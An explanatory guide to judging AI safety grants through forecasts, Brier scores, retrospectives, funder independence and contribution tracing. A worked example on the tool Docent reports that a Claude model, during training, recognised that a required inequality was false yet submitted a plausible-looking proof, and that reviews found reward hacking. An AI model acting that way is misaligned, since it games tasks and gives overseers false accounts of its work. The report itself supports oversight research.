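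A careless "with and without" question can also produce a correlation instead of an effect. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, gives an example. Claude Opus 5 estimated the probability of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages at about 62% if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models, and 8% if it did not. The gap came from the model's assumption that Congress would pass a pause only after a severe shock, not from an expectation that the pause would cause disasters. Similarly, "applicants we fund" will do better than "applicants we reject" if the fund has any skill at choosing. The grantmaker should picture one applicant on the day of the decision and compare what would happen after a yes with what would happen after a no, including how other funders and everyone else would respond.

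Judging grantees against fixed goals can penalise them for changing course when they learn something, which is a real drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI. The remedy is to write down the new goal when the plan changes and keep the old one on file. Unplanned benefits should be listed separately. Alexander thought the most important result of his programme might have been that larger funders noticed his grantees, which he had never planned. Such benefits should count, but every grant has many chances to produce one by luck, so a funder should require stronger evidence for them than for a success it predicted.

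### Scoring the forecasts

Once the date has passed, the funder can compare its probabilities with what happened. The usual measure is the **Brier score**:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Somebody who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Five invented grants work out as follows:

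| Grant and predicted outcome | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed grant: a second funder joins | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Stipend: a safety job | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Benchmark: an AI company reports results on it | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Forum research: another team uses the method | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Policy work: a bill adopts its wording | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 1.14, so the score is 1.14/5 = 0.228, slightly better than forecasting 50% for every grant. More than half of the total comes from the forum research, which succeeded despite being given a low chance. Had it failed, the score would have been 0.108. Five grants are too few to judge anyone's forecasting.

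### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022), *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, is the main published account of how they turned out. The investigator who recommends a grant can fill in a table with a probability, an event and a date, and later marks the event as true, false or not assessed. Write-ups averaged between 3 and 8 predictions. Some were about hiring or a grantee's expansion into new countries. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good" after two years, and this kind of prediction is a useful model for research that no citation database covers.

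By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had scored 743 as true or false, and 382 of those had come true.

The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events to which staff gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. Calibration was worse at the extremes. Events given a 0–10% chance had an average forecast of 6% but happened 12% of the time. Events that staff thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. On a forum copy of the Open Philanthropy results, a commenter pointed out that the small errors in several groups were all in the direction of overconfidence. The reply included the slope of a line fitted to the calibration data, where 1 would be perfect and a lower value suggests overconfidence. The 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77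 to just under 1, so the commenter was probably right.

The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, which is tiny. The 0.250 reflects how unpredictable the events were as a group, since about half of them happened. The 0.037 is resolution, the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, out of a possible 0.25. Staff knew roughly how often things work out but were much worse at predicting which ones would, perhaps because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. For comparison, untrained volunteers in their first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, though on quite different questions.

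Staff forecasts did not seem to get more accurate over time, which is disappointing because one reason for keeping the record was to improve them. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, but Prieto suspects that investigators avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

A more basic weakness of the record is that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. An investigator could choose easy events or read an ambiguous result generously, even without noticing. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and these may differ from the scored ones. Prieto's reasons against using outside judges are confidentiality, the background knowledge they would need, and the strain on grantees who would have to answer their questions. Asking a colleague to rescore a random tenth of the predictions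 would avoid most of these problems. The published totals also combine all the organisation's causes, including vaccines and cage-free eggs, so they provide little evidence about its AI safety grantmakers.

There seem to be no newer accuracy figures from the organisation. Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting projects on 30 March 2026. According to the fund's page, its own grantmakers still often predict the results of grants, but the page doesn't give their accuracy. The closest thing to an update is from GiveWell, which by 2024 had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. Events its staff thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, events they gave an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time. These forecasts, again mostly outside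 AI safety, show the same tendency towards overconfidence.

People disagree about whether any of this improves decisions. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold argues that nearly $100 million of philanthropic money has gone into forecasting with little visible benefit. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that his group's work had informed important decisions, but that much of the evidence is confidential. Prieto acknowledged that some colleagues saw little connection between their predictions and their decisions. The criticism applies most strongly to paying for platforms and tournaments. A table that takes five minutes to fill in needs much less justification, and would be useful even if the probabilities were mediocre, because it records in advance what the grant was for.

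### Eighteen forecasts for 2028

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, from August 2026, is the broadest attempt to do this for AI safety. The company used its tool to estimate the chance of success for 18 proposals open to donors at the end of July. It made three forecasts for each proposal, assuming a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining request or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

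FutureSearch asked a version of the same question about each of the 18 proposals, specifying the outsider and the action: by the end of 2028, will a named outsider take a publicly documented action that requires substantial resources and relies on work the project produced after 1 August 2026? The question tests uptake, so passing citations and social media attention do not count. The table uses six of the projects to show the range, and its last column divides the funding requested by the gain in percentage points.

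| Project | Predicted outcome | Request | Donor gives nothing | Donor gives all | Cost per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians on its statements | $1M | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47M | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or safety institutes document use of its tools | $1.96M | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
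| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

ControlAI, which campaigns for legislators' support, had the largest gain. It claims more than 125 supporters in the UK's legislatures and more than 30 in Canada, but only sitting members of the European Parliament or the national parliaments of G7 countries other than the US count toward the question, and ControlAI must list them individually. FutureSearch put the starting number at 120 to 130, so reaching 250 would take about four new names a month for 29 months. In its forecast, a gift of $250,000 would add 25 to 45 signatures and raise the chance of success from 39% to 54%. A total of $1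 million would raise it to 70%, so the first quarter of the money accounts for nearly half of the gain.

Timaeus, a technical research group, had a better chance of success than ControlAI without the donor's help, but the full $589,000 raised that chance only from 46% to 49%. Timaeus has merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, so one more gift would change little. An evaluator who looked only at results in 2028 could easily miss this funder displacement. If two outside groups did take up Timaeus's methods, a donor who had paid the $589,000 would seem to have made a successful grant, even though the forecast implies that the money probably made no difference.

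Across the whole list, too, most of the successes expected with full funding would have happened anyway. The 18 forecasts add up to 5.9 expected successes if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if every project gets its full request.

Asking the same question about different projects makes them comparable but leaves out some outcomes. FutureSearch excluded the community space Mox and the debate show Doom Debates because neither fits a test of documented use. AI Safety Camp is on the list, but the rules don't count hiring, so its forecast doesn't cover its participants' careers. Transluce gets no credit for private use of its tools inside companies, although one company has named a Transluce tool in an official document. The outcomes also differ in difficulty and worth. A legislator's signature takes fairly little effort, and ten points on that scale may matter less than three points on another.

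None of these forecasts will resolve until the end of 2028, and FutureSearch sells the tool that made them. Its evidence for the tool's accuracy comes from other questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasters on 1,417 questions about events that had already happened, giving them only a frozen set of documents. The company's forecaster beat the best single AI agent by 0.011 on the Brier score. That advantage is real but small, and the questions were not about what a donation would change. Questions about donations are harder to check because each project will receive only one amount of money, and nobody will see what other amounts would have done.

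FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent. Claude Code put ControlAI's chance of success without a donation at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's tool, because it accepted the group's own count of supporters. It put the GPAI Policy Lab's chance at 28%, compared with 11%, partly because it found favourable evidence that the tool had missed, such as the lab director's seat on an EU expert panel. These gaps of 16 and 17 points are as large as the estimated effect of full funding for most of the 18 projects. Such errors may partly cancel when the forecast without funding is subtracted from the forecast with it, but a donor should not read much into a difference of 10 points.

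### When eight failures out of ten is a good result

Some of the 18 proposals are unlikely to succeed even with full funding, which is common in hits-based giving. PauseAI US, for example, has a 15% chance of getting ten members of Congress to sign its letter.

Suppose a fund makes ten grants, forecasts a 20% chance of success for each, and two succeed. The 80% failure rate is what the fund expected, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. If another fund had made the same grants but forecast 60% for each, its score would be 0.32. It would have misjudged the grants badly, since two or fewer would succeed only about 1% of the time if 60% were right. Without written forecasts, an evaluator would see the same 80% failure rate for both funds and couldn't tell which had judged its grants better.

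The first fund's result is only weak evidence that its forecasts were accurate. If the true chance of success had been 10%, it would still have seen exactly two successes 19% of the time, compared with 30% if the chance was 20%. It would need several dozen grants to tell these apart. Its score of 0.16 looks better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217, but only because it is easier to score well when successes are rare. A fund that gives every grant a 20% chance of success has a resolution of zero, so it has shown no ability to tell its better grants from its worse ones.

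Good forecasting doesn't make the grants worth their price either. The fund spent $400,000 and got two successes, or $200,000 per success. If every project had a 5% chance of succeeding without the grant, the grants added an expected 1.5 successes, at about $267,000 each. Whether a new safety researcher or a new test inside an AI company is worth $267,000 depends on the theory of change, not the Brier score.

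## Reviewing past grants one by one

A **retrospective** takes a set of past grants and judges each one on what has happened since. Many older AI safety grants have no forecast attached, only a short public description of what the money was for, so the reviewer has to work out what the funder hoped for as well as what happened.

### How to run a retrospective

The reviewer should fix the list of grants before looking any of them up. The simplest choice is every grant from one or two funding rounds, since nobody can suspect the reviewer of picking favourites. The grants should be at least two years old, so that slow projects have had time to produce something. If the reviewer leaves any out, for example because a grantee is a friend, the report should give the number and value of the omitted grants.

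Next, the reviewer searches public sources for the work promised in the grant description, then for anything else the grantee has done since. The reviewer spends about the same time on each grant.

A search finds only what people put online, so the reviewer also has to ask the grantees. One easy way is to send them a form that includes what they wrote in their application, and ask how far they got, what they did instead, and what exists that a search would miss. Grantees have an obvious reason to judge their own work generously, so the reviewer should closely check a small random sample of the answers and tell everyone in advance that this will happen.

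The rating should compare the result with what the funder expected at the time, ideally in a written forecast. Applying today's standards instead can be unfair, because standards can change for reasons unrelated to a project's quality. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its bar at the end of 2022 because money had become scarcer, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier that year.

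Some grants will still be a blank at the end, and the reviewer should report them as a separate category instead of guessing.

People discussing the LTFF have suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the LTFF paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024. Spending 2% of that on evaluation would have paid for about $107,000 of reviewing, or $760 per grant, which is perhaps a day or two of one person's time.

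### Sempere's review of 23 grants

The best-known review of this kind is small and cost very little. Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked at the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, when it had begun to make more speculative grants and to explain them in public. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly did not contact anyone. He was aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". The results were as follows:

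| Rating | Grants | Money | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Grants worth $325,750, just over 40% of the money, did as well as expected or better. If all six grants with very little information had also succeeded, the share would be 76%. Counting grants instead of dollars gives a range of 48% to 74%. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. If those five count as unknown, the range by money widens to between 33% and 81%.

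Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is at or below the bottom of both narrower ranges. He found this intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader thought the results were so positive that the fund must be taking little risk. Another pointed out that, excluding the unknowns, six grants beat expectations, five met them and six fell short, which looks like good calibration.

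The table can't settle this argument because it doesn't record how much any success was worth. One of the six grants in the top row could have produced 99% of the value, or all six could have exceeded expectations without mattering much. Sempere later called this omission one of the things he liked least about the review. It is also unclear whose expectations he was using. He explained that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasoning, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

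#### Two worked cases

Sempere published his reasoning for only two of the grants. One gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His YouTube videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming Miles received a grant of that size each year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, though $78,000 for 963,000 views is nearer 8. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund was not solely responsible for the results, but even 30 cents a view seemed cheap to Sempere. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

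The rating is based on view counts, and Sempere acknowledged that what matters is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. The rating also depends on when the grant is reviewed. In 2024, the fund reported another grant to Miles, of $121,575. Zhang and colleagues were still very happy with his videos, but he had made none for about a year before releasing a long one.

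The other case was Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who received $50,000 to run Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere found the centre hard to assess because its website was in Russian, so he wrote to Matyuhin, who replied that the grant had kept the centre going until it became financially independent in 2020. It had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. He thought the case for the centre's impact was about the same as three years earlier, so the rating mainly reflects its survival, and the evidence for that came from Matyuhin himself.

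#### The silent grantees

Many grantees had little online presence. Sempere first took this as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. He doesn't say how many. This is still the most useful finding for anyone planning another review, because a reviewer who relies only on searches will underrate grantees who don't have a website.

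A reviewer who doesn't have time to contact every grantee whose results are unknown can contact a random sample of them. Suppose a fund has made 100 grants, of which 40 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 left no trace. The success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The reviewer picks 10 of the 30 unknowns at random, phones them until they answer, and finds that 4 succeeded. That suggests about 12 of the 30 succeeded, for an overall rate of 52%. Ten is a small sample, so the true rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 62%, but ten conversations have narrowed the range from 30 percentage points to about 18.

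Sempere also noticed that grantees who already had experience with the work they proposed did much better. A fund could respond by asking applicants to do some of the work unpaid first, though that would exclude anyone who can't afford to.

### The missing video game

In 2024 an outside critic went through the public grants database of EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, and found some results that surprised him. His main example was $100,000 that the fund had approved in July 2022 for a company called Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. This is the difficulty of building an AI that won't interfere with people's ability to switch it off. Almost two years later the critic could find no mention of the game except on the fund's own page. The only game the company had released was a city-building simulator from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

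The fund manager who had been the main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again. The manager argued in its defence that money had been unusually plentiful in mid-2022, that most early-stage projects like this come to nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer at market rates. The fund believed that the grantee had worked the promised hours. It had not made any payments conditional on progress.

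The defence that most such projects fail is reasonable when a game changes nobody's mind, but weaker when no game gets made. One reader argued that a grantee paid to make videos or games should nearly always produce some, even if nobody can predict whether they will find an audience. Even a popular game can be hard to judge. An earlier one about an AI that makes paperclips had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One person at the LTFF knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it, while someone else in the discussion knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it.

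The critic said he had found numerous other cases, many of them worse, including creators who made barely any content and independent researchers with no published papers. He didn't list them, and he chose this example because it involved a company rather than a private individual. One bad grant and an unspecified number of others can't show how often the fund's grants failed. A lack of published papers is also weak evidence against researchers who may have posted their work on a forum.

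The fund's grantees sent it progress reports every six months, and one of its managers asked the critic for his list to compare with them. The manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluation. The manager said it had already commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and that doing better would probably be a priority for the second half of the year. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement in 2026 contains no review of individual grants. The fund made more than 820 grants, and the fullest public assessment of how a set of them turned out is still Sempere's table of 23.

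### What grantees keep private

Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant he rated but kept the full document private. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He expected some grantees to find a public review stressful or unfair. Most had taken risky bets in good faith, and a bad review could change how other people treated them. He also knew that his judgements were speculative and that any mistake would harm almost entirely the person being reviewed.

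Many grantees prefer privacy even without a review. Bergal and colleagues report that of the $12.16 million the LTFF paid out between January 2022 and April 2023, $1.41 million, or 12%, went to 52 grantees who asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. In the following eleven months, according to Zhang and colleagues, 13 grantees who received $529,819 made the same request, and another 25 who received $790,251 asked the fund to publish the grant without their names. These 38 grantees received about a quarter of the money paid out in that period. Even if an outsider judged every other grant perfectly, their estimate of the success rate could be off by up to 25 percentage points.

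Anonymous grantees don't necessarily have failures to hide. One got $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnology, where publishing the details could be dangerous. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the grant, thought it might be among the fund's three best biosecurity grants of the year. But he had grown slightly more sceptical of anonymity, because he suspected that some people asked for it only to avoid the annoyance of having a public funder. Another manager disagreed with him.

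The privacy argument is strong for a named person who spent six months on an idea that didn't work. It is weaker for an organisation that raises money from the public, and it hardly applies to totals. The main drawback of publishing only totals is that readers can't see what the reviewer counted as a success, so they can't tell whether a 40% success rate is good or bad. A fund can largely avoid this problem by giving an independent reviewer confidential access to everything, then publishing the totals, the rating rules and the individual evaluations that grantees agree to make public. At least one 2019 grantee told Sempere publicly that he could publish their evaluation.

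### When one grant holds half the value

Even a reviewer with full access may not have time to study every grant, and random sampling works badly when a few grants matter far more than the rest. Suppose a fund has made 50 grants. One is worth 49 units of value and each of the others is worth 1, so the first accounts for half the total. A reviewer who studies 20 grants at random has a 60% chance (30/50) of missing the most valuable one.

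The true average value is 1.96 units per grant. If the sample misses the grant worth 49 units, the reviewer will estimate the average at 1, about half the true figure. If the sample includes it, the estimate is (49 + 19)/20 = 3.4, which is 73% too high. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but no single review would come close to the true average.

A better plan is to look quickly at all 50 grants, ask the grantees and the grantmakers which ones they think went best, study those for certain, and sample only from the rest:

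estimated total = value of the grants studied for certain + (M/m) × value found in the sample

Here M is the number of remaining grants and m is the number the reviewer samples from them. If the quick look identifies the big grant, the reviewer samples 19 of the other 49 and gets 49 + (49/19) × 19 = 98, which is the right answer, with the same 20 detailed reviews. If the big success is quiet and unpublished, the quick look may miss it, and the estimate again depends on whether the sample happens to include it.

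Reviewing every grant doesn't help if there are too few of them. If one grant in 50 becomes a large success, a set of 23 has a 63% chance of containing none. So even if Sempere's review was accurate about all 23 grants, donors could have learned little from it about the value of the fund's approach.

### Manifund's best grants

A funder can also show donors only its successes. The platform Manifund gives AI safety experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets to give away. In an appeal for its next round, Manifund (2026) argues that a handful of good results is enough to show that the programme is worthwhile under hits-based giving. It used an AI model to rank all its past regrants and presented six of the top eight. Those six account for about $740,000 of the $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

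If a single grant did more good than the whole programme cost, and the others did no harm overall, then the programme was worth funding, and nobody needs a random sample to establish that. But one success is weak evidence of how the next $5 million will do. Manifund's totals for 2023 include 27 technical AI safety projects. If each had just a 3% chance of growing into something big, regardless of the grantmaker's skill, there would be a 56% chance of at least one such success.

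Manifund's leading example is Timaeus, the research group from FutureSearch's list of forecasts. It began as a six-month project to test whether researchers can understand a neural network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives the funding history:

- August 2023: $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors, its first funding
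- Autumn 2023: $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- 2024: more from both
- 2025: $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving
- June 2026: a merger into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving

Manifund then estimates what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the $143,000 into $7.6 million, enough to pay for all of Manifund's regranting so far.

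That conclusion is fragile. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and that the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The 20% is a guess. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year, but ignores the fact that each sale shrinks the stakes of earlier investors. If a startup sells 20% of itself in each of three later rounds, its first investors keep only 51% of their original share. The calculation changes as follows:

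| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund's version | 53× | $7.6M |
| Only the guaranteed $108M counts | 36× | $5.15M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27× | $3.8M |
| Later rounds dilute the first donors | 27× | $3.9M |
| All three changes | 9× | $1.3M |

Any one of the three changes brings the value below the $5.2 million the grant is supposed to have paid back. A ninefold return would still be impressive, but it is a return in money raised. A charity that raises more has persuaded funders that it will do good work, and most of the work the $160 million will pay for hasn't happened yet.

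The research itself is a better test. Timaeus (2024) listed four papers in an account of its first months, and noted that two were mostly or entirely complete before it launched in October 2023. The August grant can't have paid for much of those two. Yet when the group applied to Manifund for more money, it cited all four as evidence that its Manifund-supported research had succeeded. A reviewer who only counted papers would give the first grant too much credit.

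Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* shows what became of that second application. The group asked for $670,000 to do four projects and received $80,680. In a final report in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped, its founder, Jesse Hoogland, reported on each project. The group never published the first, a new kind of safety test, though some of its ideas went into a later paper. It didn't build the proposed detector for hidden behaviours in models, and somebody else completed a similar project. Work on why models prefer simple solutions led to a position paper and contributed to a 2026 conference paper. The group didn't do the fourth project, on a way of getting past models' safety training, but studied related questions elsewhere. That seems a fair result for 12% of the requested money, and the report is a good model for other grantees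 because Hoogland says plainly which projects didn't happen.

### Is later funding independent evidence?

Reviewers often count later support from another funder as a success, because it is easy to check and the second funder has presumably looked at the work. But AI safety funders talk to each other, share advisers and sometimes share money, so the second funder's decision may not be independent of the first's.

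Several of these connections appear in the history of Timaeus. Evan Hubinger was one of the four regrantors behind its first grant, and Timaeus (2023) named him as an adviser in its launch announcement. According to Manifund (2025), public comments by Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, another of the four, probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the $455,000 was partly a result of the first funders' opinion and can't fully count as an independent one. Adam Gleave, who supported the second Manifund application, disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that its founder worked from his organisation's office space. He also said that he hadn't examined the research in depth and that nobody should defer to him on it.

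Funders can also be connected financially. Bergal and colleagues note that Coefficient Giving supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. If both then funded the same researcher, the two grants would partly come from the same donor.

A second funder's grant is weaker evidence that a project is good if that funder sometimes follows the first funder's recommendation. Suppose a reviewer thinks a project is equally likely to be good or weak, and that a second funder judging independently would support 60% of good projects and 20% of weak ones. A grant from that funder should raise the reviewer's confidence that the project is good from 50% to 75% (0.6/0.8). If half the time the second funder simply follows the first funder's recommendation to fund, it will support 80% of good projects and 60% of weak ones, and its grant should raise the reviewer's confidence only to 57% (0.8/1.4).

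Funders also influence each other in ways other than copying. Some grantmakers reportedly hold back when they expect Coefficient Giving to pay for a project, so the lack of a later grant from them may not mean they thought badly of it.

The $160 million grant is especially hard to interpret as a judgment of Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's description of it names Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. But four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus. The two groups had already worked together, which Resolution gives as one of the main reasons they joined forces. Irving and his colleagues had seen Timaeus's work up close and were staking their careers on it, so their decision to join forces is probably better evidence of the work's quality than the size of the grant that followed.

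A reviewer can find out how independent a later grant was by asking the second funder whom it consulted and whether it would have looked at the project without the first grant. If the second funder commissioned its own technical review from people with no ties to the grantee, its decision should count for much more.

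## Tracing the influence of research outside journals

A later grant shows that another funder liked a project, but not that anyone used the work. Evaluators therefore look for **uptake**, which is documented use of a grantee's work by someone outside the project, and then try to work out what that use changed.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

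| Evidence | Why it counts | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's report on a new model, or a government evaluation, names the work | The user has put it in an official document and has little reason to invent it | Most private use never appears, and a name in a report may reflect a very small role |
| Testimony from the user | Only the user knows what they would have done otherwise | People are generous to friends and forget other influences |
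| Later work that builds on it | Other researchers spent their own time on it | They may have chosen it because it was easy to extend, or repeated its mistakes |
| Expert ratings | Experts can judge work that nobody has used yet | Experts disagree with each other and follow fashions |
| Forum votes | Many people vote, at no cost to the funder | Votes reward readable posts by well-known authors |

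The order isn't fixed. If an engineer can point to code she rewrote after reading a post, that is better evidence of influence than a company report that lists a tool among a dozen others.

For a forum post, the evaluator can search company reports, code repositories and later posts for the title and any term the author coined. For a software tool, the evaluator can start with a list of the organisations that use it. Download counts are less helpful, because automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times. Advice to a company is the hardest to trace, but the evaluator may find dated emails, or drafts of a plan from before and after the advice.

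Grantees can usually suggest people to contact. The evaluator should also talk to someone the grantee did not suggest and, before mentioning the grantee, ask what has changed in that person's work. If a user brings up the grantee's research unprompted, that is much better evidence of influence than if they only agree that it was useful.

### Contribution tracing

*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) introduced a method called contribution tracing and illustrated it with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The evaluator states exactly what influence the work is supposed to have had, lists the evidence they would expect to find if the claim were true and if it were false, and then looks for that evidence.

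A claim of influence has to be narrow enough to test. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) uses the example of one organisation's influence on another's strategy. "X influenced Y's strategy" is too vague, but an evaluator can test whether Y used a particular report by X to write a particular document, and whether that document then shaped one section of the strategy. The evaluator also writes down a rival explanation, such as Y having used a similar report from somebody else.

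For each possible observation, the evaluator estimates the chance of seeing it if the claim is true (S) and if it is false (F). If p is the evaluator's confidence in the claim beforehand, finding the observation changes it to:

new confidence = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this formula to Befani's own probabilities, starting from 50% confidence.

| Observation | Chance if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
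| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| They share large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| X gave Y confidential drafts of its report | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Broad agreement is what evaluators call a hoop test. A claim of influence has to pass it, but passing is weak evidence because two organisations writing about the same subject will often agree. Identical text is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports the claim. According to the evaluation website BetterEvaluation, failing to find a smoking gun weakens a claim without ruling it out, and evidence that would confirm a claim if found and rule it out if absent is rare in practice.

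Documents that share pages of text will nearly always agree broadly, so once the evaluator has found the shared text, the broad agreement adds almost no further evidence. Applying the formula to every row in turn would therefore be a mistake, because it treats the observations as independent.

The probabilities are guesses, and an evaluator who wants the claim to be true will tend to guess F too low. In Befani's example, a member of Y's staff who is on good terms with X credits X with the strategy. A biased evaluator would treat this as a smoking gun and ignore the person's reasons for being kind. Befani advises evaluators to be suspicious of low values of F when somebody has a stake in the claim. An evaluator who is uncomfortable with single figures can use ranges. If the chance of finding identical text without any influence is between 5% and 15%, confidence after finding it is between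 77% and 91%.

Contribution tracing shows whether the work played a part in a change, but a funder would also like to know whether the change would have happened without it. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016), a briefing that applied the method to research in Uganda, argues that too many factors lie behind a policy change for evaluators to use the usual comparison between what happened and what would otherwise have happened. It proposes checking whether a clearly defined process took place instead. That is reasonable when a comparison is impossible, but an evaluator could be 95% sure that an organisation used a grantee's report even if the organisation would have written the same strategy a month later from another report.

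### A worked example: Docent

On 24 March 2025, the non-profit AI lab Transluce released a preview of Docent, software for examining what AI agents did. Agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, and the record of a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists finding corrupted tasks and unexpected behaviour among the tool's uses.

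Two months later, Anthropic named Docent in its system card for Claude 4, a company report on the new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic had used Docent and its own tool, Clio, to review a sample of the model's behaviour during training. This review revealed reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without properly doing the task, and some tasks that were impossible by mistake. In one of these, Claude Opus 4 had to prove an inequality that fails when all three variables are −1, since it would then require 18 ≤ 0. The model recognised this in its reasoning but still submitted a plausible-looking proof.

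An evaluator could break the claim that Docent made Claude safer into five links:

| Link | Expected if true | Expected if false | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docent was available in time | A release before the card | A release afterwards | Preview two months before |
| Anthropic used it | Anthropic says so itself | Only Transluce says so | Named and linked in the card |
| It helped to find problems | Findings credited to Docent | Findings credited to other methods | Findings credited to Docent and Clio together |
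| Anthropic fixed something as a result | A fix tied to a finding | Findings listed without a fix | No fix tied to Docent in the account of the review |
| The use continued | Docent named in later cards | Another tool in its place | No later mention |

The second link is nearly certain. Suppose a company names an outside tool in 30% of the cards for models on which it used the tool, and mistakenly in 0.1% of the cards for other models. If an evaluator is 50% confident that the company used the tool on a particular model, seeing the tool named in that model's card raises their confidence to 99.7%. Not seeing it lowers their confidence only to 41%, because companies so often leave out tools they used.

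FutureSearch reports that no flagship system card from Anthropic or OpenAI since Claude 4 has named any of Transluce's tools. This is fairly weak evidence that the companies stopped using Docent, because they may have kept using it without mentioning it. They may also have moved to something else, such as Inspect Scout, a similar open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

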